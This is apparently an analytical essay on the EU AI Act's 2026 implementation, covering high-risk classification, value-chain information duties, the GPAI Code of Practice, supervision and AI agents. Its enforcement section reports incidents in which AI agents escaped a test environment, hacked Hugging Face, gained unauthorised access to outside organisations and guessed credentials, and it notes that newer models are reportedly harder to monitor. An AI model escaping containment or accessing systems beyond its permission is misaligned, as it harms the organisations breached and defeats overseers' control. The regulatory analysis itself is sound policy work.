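The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret Article 6 and give practical examples. Schnurr had read the draft but still asked for guidance on when using a GPAI system brings it under the high-risk rules, particularly when that use develops gradually through staff habits. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will start from them, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

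### Which duties already apply

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Before the Omnibus, the European Commission (2025) expected the duties for systems on the Annex III list to apply from August 2026, and those for systems in regulated products from August 2027. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively because, according to its preamble, the technical standards and national authorities were late. It also took machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

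The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 25 is in the third section, so the rules on becoming a high-risk provider are also postponed, along with the improved duty to help and the written agreements. Some rules for systems already apply, including the prohibitions and the transparency duties. Providers of generative systems must mark their output as AI-generated, and the extra time to comply for systems on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December.

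A developer must already explain its model to a company building a CV tool, but that company does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements that the explanation is meant to help with. This gives the company time to collect documentation before it needs it, but nobody will know whether the documentation is good enough for a conformity assessment until companies start doing these assessments.

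Older systems also get a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a CV tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the underlying model may well count as a significant change, so a seller that depends on another company's API might lose the grace period when the developer retires the old model.

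### Duties without the information to meet them

The main criticism of this arrangement is that downstream companies have duties they cannot meet without help. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, reports that several observers reached this conclusion about high-risk providers in complex supply chains. Suppose a company sells a CV tool built on another company's assistant, and the assistant's maker rents the model from its developer. The assistant's maker may know little about the model, the seller has no contract with the developer, and the developer may not know that its model ranks job applicants. Article 25(4) seems to require the seller to have a written agreement with both the assistant's maker and the developer.

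Teichmann defends the allocation with four criteria: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who can act. An HR department should foresee that a hiring tool might discriminate, and only a hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients. A developer that had to make such checks for every customer would probably either forbid the riskier uses or charge all its customers for checking a few.

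These criteria justify giving the seller of a CV tool the duty to test it for discrimination. The seller can do much of this testing with access to the model, without knowing how the developer trained it. For example, it can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. The seller relies more on the developer for information about the quality of the original training data, security weaknesses, and forthcoming updates that could change the rankings.

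Finding a fault is also easier than correcting it. If the model consistently ranks foreign names lower, the seller can do little except remove names from the CVs or stop using the model. Teichmann acknowledges that often only developers can correct such problems, yet he concludes that the framework gives no actor tasks beyond its reach. This is too generous, because an employer that has repurposed a chatbot for screening has such a task when its supplier has opted out of helping.

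Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing chain of contracts. The seller would ask the assistant's maker, which would ask the model's developer. This is more practical than having the seller track down every supplier, and Article 53(1)(b) already requires the developer to inform the assistant's maker. The Act provides little support for later steps, which Schnurr concedes would depend on the contracts between suppliers.

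He would also limit what customers can demand. They could request only information they need for a specific duty, and the more a component affects the system's risks, the more its supplier would have to disclose. Suppliers could publish general facts and share test results in confidence. They could show their most sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses, to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this last option, since the supplier owes its help to the provider of the high-risk system.

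More controversially, Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses under Article 25(4) too, unless they had marketed their product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. He worries that suppliers facing uncertain or excessive demands will stop serving high-risk customers, including those in medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. The worry is reasonable, but a general right to exclude these uses would make it easier for suppliers to turn such customers away. It would also suit large suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes both of Schnurr's papers, although he alone is responsible for their conclusions.

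Both papers predate the final Omnibus, which addresses part of the criticism by specifying what initial providers must hand over and by adding fines. The Omnibus rightly keeps the duties with the company that knows how the system will be used, and gives that company a stronger claim to information. The opt-out in Article 25(2) weakens this claim most where the new provider knows least about the system. The AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small companies with little bargaining power against a large developer. Until the high-risk rules apply, the seller of a CV tool can rely on Article 53(1)(b) for information about the model but has to negotiate for anything more.

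## The Code of Practice, the supervisors and AI agents

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but does not name the tests or safeguards. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with more than a thousand participants from industry, academia and civil society, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. The Act gives model providers a leading role in drawing up such codes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports complaints from the final weeks of drafting that several US providers had privileged access and too much influence on the text.

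### What signing the Code does

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of GPAI models and correspond to the duties in Article 53. The safety and security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. Article 56 allows other providers to limit their participation to the Article 53 duties.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available. Article 55(2) repeats this for the systemic-risk duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

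Following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to assume that the provider complies unless they can show otherwise. Article 53(4) reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, and recital 41 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus confirms that codes do not grant it, so Gardhouse and colleagues are mistaken in writing that the Code does. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still broken the Act, although this would be awkward, because the Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

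The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes its assessment. Signing the Code still has practical advantages. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that providers that don't sign may receive more requests for information. It also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines.

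Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign and still opposes the Code publicly. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

### Testing the model inside a system

The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, which shows whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories also commit to answering downstream providers' justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days. This gives the seller of a CV tool a deadline that Article 53(1)(b) does not set. But the Act's minimum list for downstream providers does not include training compute, which developers have to report only to authorities. A company that fine-tunes a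 model may therefore still not learn the compute figure it needs for the one-third test.

The safety chapter goes further into the territory of systems. A provider first looks for any risks that its model's capabilities could create and checks whether they meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Whatever it finds, it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
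- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The evaluations must show what the model can do in practice, including with tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, run programs and act in many steps). A developer that only asked its model questions about hacking could miss what the model can do with a command line and several hours. The provider combines the results with scenarios, estimates of harm and monitoring after release, and independent evaluators take part. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If it is not, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

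The provider describes this work to the AI Office in a framework, which covers its general approach, and in a report on the particular model. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a provider acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late.

Measure 5.1 of the Code lists possible safeguards. Some change the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Others do not change its parameters, such as filters on inputs and outputs, gradual release to more users, and tools for identifying agents and monitoring incidents. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions, a filter made of fixed rules is part of the system, yet the Code accepts it as a way to meet a duty for models.

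The Code therefore follows the split between models and systems in deciding who has the duties, but much less in deciding what the duties cover. The model's developer remains responsible, and it has to examine systems to meet its duties. This makes sense, because a model can do nothing until software runs it. However, a filter protects only the products that include it. A developer can run a filter in its own chatbot and API, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out, and a downstream provider can add tools that the developer never tested.

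The Code also leaves much to the provider's judgement. Providers are expected to choose measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art" and give reasons for their choice, but none of the safeguards for agents is compulsory. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to produce conflicting interpretations and complicate enforcement. Some discretion was unavoidable, because a fixed list of tests from mid-2025 would have become outdated, but the AI Office now needs people who can tell a good justification from a weak one.

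### Who supervises what

The AI Office supervises GPAI models, while national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on the market are safe, supervise most AI systems. Article 75 makes an exception for systems whose provider also developed the model, and the Omnibus rewrote it in July 2026. Under the amended article, the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

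- **Systems built on a GPAI model by the model's own provider**, or by another company in the same corporate group.
- **Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine**, or that are one themselves, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems related to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

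Suppose a start-up sells a CV tool built on another company's model. The AI Office supervises the model's developer, while national authorities supervise the start-up and the employers that use the tool. If the developer sells the same tool itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool, because recruitment is not one of the exceptions. The employers stay under national supervision unless they belong to the developer's group. If the developer buys the start-up, the AI Office takes over supervision of the unchanged tool.

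A single supervisor helps because a fault may come from the model or from the software around it, and the AI Office can investigate both. It has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. It can order access to a system, inspect and seal business premises, impose fines and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company keeps refusing to cooperate, the Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

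National authorities still assist with inspections, and the AI Office must notify them before it withdraws a system from their market. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the system is already harming people.

### Enforcement since August 2026

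Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, restrict access to them in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or have systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

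More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests were about safety. Those about copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. A company that cannot get the documentation required by Article 53(1)(b) can now report the model's developer, but it may hesitate when its own product depends on that developer's goodwill.

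Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

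In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had gone back to them to ask how many incidents there had been, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

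Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, partly because the incidents happened during testing. If the model was still in development and not yet on the EU market, its developer could argue that the definition of a GPAI model excludes it. The Commission declined to say which of the model versions are available in the EU. But the Commission counts development as part of a model's lifecycle, so a developer that later sells the model in the EU would have to answer for how it managed risks during development. OpenAI itself notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to a Euractiv headline. This makes it harder for the company to argue that the Act is irrelevant.

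The incidents also show why it matters that the Code addresses systems. A model breaks into computers using the tools and software around it, so what escaped was a system. The AI Office nevertheless approached the companies as providers of models. The high-risk rules do not apply yet and would probably not cover a cybersecurity test anyway. The Code, however, requires providers to assess four risks, two of which are cyberattacks and loss of control.

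AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the Commission insists the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. So far, the publicly known enforcement steps are requests for information. In an open letter in November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check.

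The AI Office's staffing supports their concern. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the unit responsible for AI safety. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, an independent organisation that employs about 30 people and focuses almost entirely on evaluating the risks of agents. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and far more at the leading companies. It is also unclear where the office will get the computing power for its own evaluations. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

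### AI agents as the hard case

AI agents are systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight, for example by searching the web, running code or sending emails. The Act has no separate category for them, and the European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that the Act does not need one. An agent typically contains at least one GPAI model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it a system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The rules for systems include the ban on harmful manipulation and the transparency duties. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive when the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

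Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to agents but argue that it fits them badly. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with an improved model and better oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The surroundings and the people using the system made the difference, and neither the rules for models nor those for systems capture these factors well.

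Their first objection is that the Act regulates models and systems as separate artefacts and mostly classifies them in advance, by training compute or intended purpose. But an agent's risk also depends on its tools and permissions. An office assistant becomes more dangerous when its user gives it access to the company's bank account, but the Act imposes no new duties because the assistant's purpose and training compute stay the same. Laws in California and New York instead impose duties on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids some of the classification problems but may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

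They call their second objection the "many-hands problem". Suppose a start-up builds a recruiting agent on another company's model. The agent finds candidates through an outside search service, ranks them and sends invitations. Then it stops inviting people from a particular region. The cause could be an update to the model, the start-up's instructions, a change in the search service or the employer's settings, and no single company can see all four. If the search service is neither a model provider nor a system provider, the Act applies to it mainly through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires for high-risk systems.

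Human oversight has the same weakness. An agent's provider needs detailed knowledge of the model to design an agent that people can understand and stop, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the model developer's disclosure duties too limited to provide it. A stop button also helps little once an agent has sent emails or made payments.

The third objection concerns the supervisors. In the recruiting example, the AI Office would question the model's developer, while national authorities would question the start-up and the employer, possibly in two different countries. Much of what these authorities know comes from documents that companies prepare before release, but an agent's problems often appear only in use. The Act also instructs national authorities to act on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but lets the Commission decide whether to act against a model.

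The main reply is that both sets of duties can apply to the same agent, so each can cover risks that the other misses. Developers of the most advanced models must test them with tools attached for dangers that could arise in any product. The provider of a high-risk agent must manage the risks of its particular use for as long as the agent is on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this overlap and focus on agents to which both sets of duties apply.

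The reply works well for a recruiting agent built on a leading model, at least once the high-risk rules apply. It is weaker for an agent that manages an inbox or writes software, because those uses are not on the high-risk list. The model duties then have to address most of the danger, even though the model's developer cannot know which permissions each user will grant. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Commission's draft guidelines as treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. If the final version confirms this, more agents will come under both the model duties and the high-risk duties, though providers could still avoid the high-risk duties by carefully excluding such uses.

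The amended Article 75 partly resolves the objection about supervisors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell agents built on their own models, and the AI Office can now examine both the model and the agent for most of these products. The amendment does not help with the start-up's recruiting agent.

The many-hands problem is the hardest to address because overlapping duties do not give anyone the missing information. The start-up still cannot see what changed in the model or the search service, and no authority is responsible for gathering all the information. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the Act. This would be a modest improvement, but it would let that body notice when several companies report the same fault.
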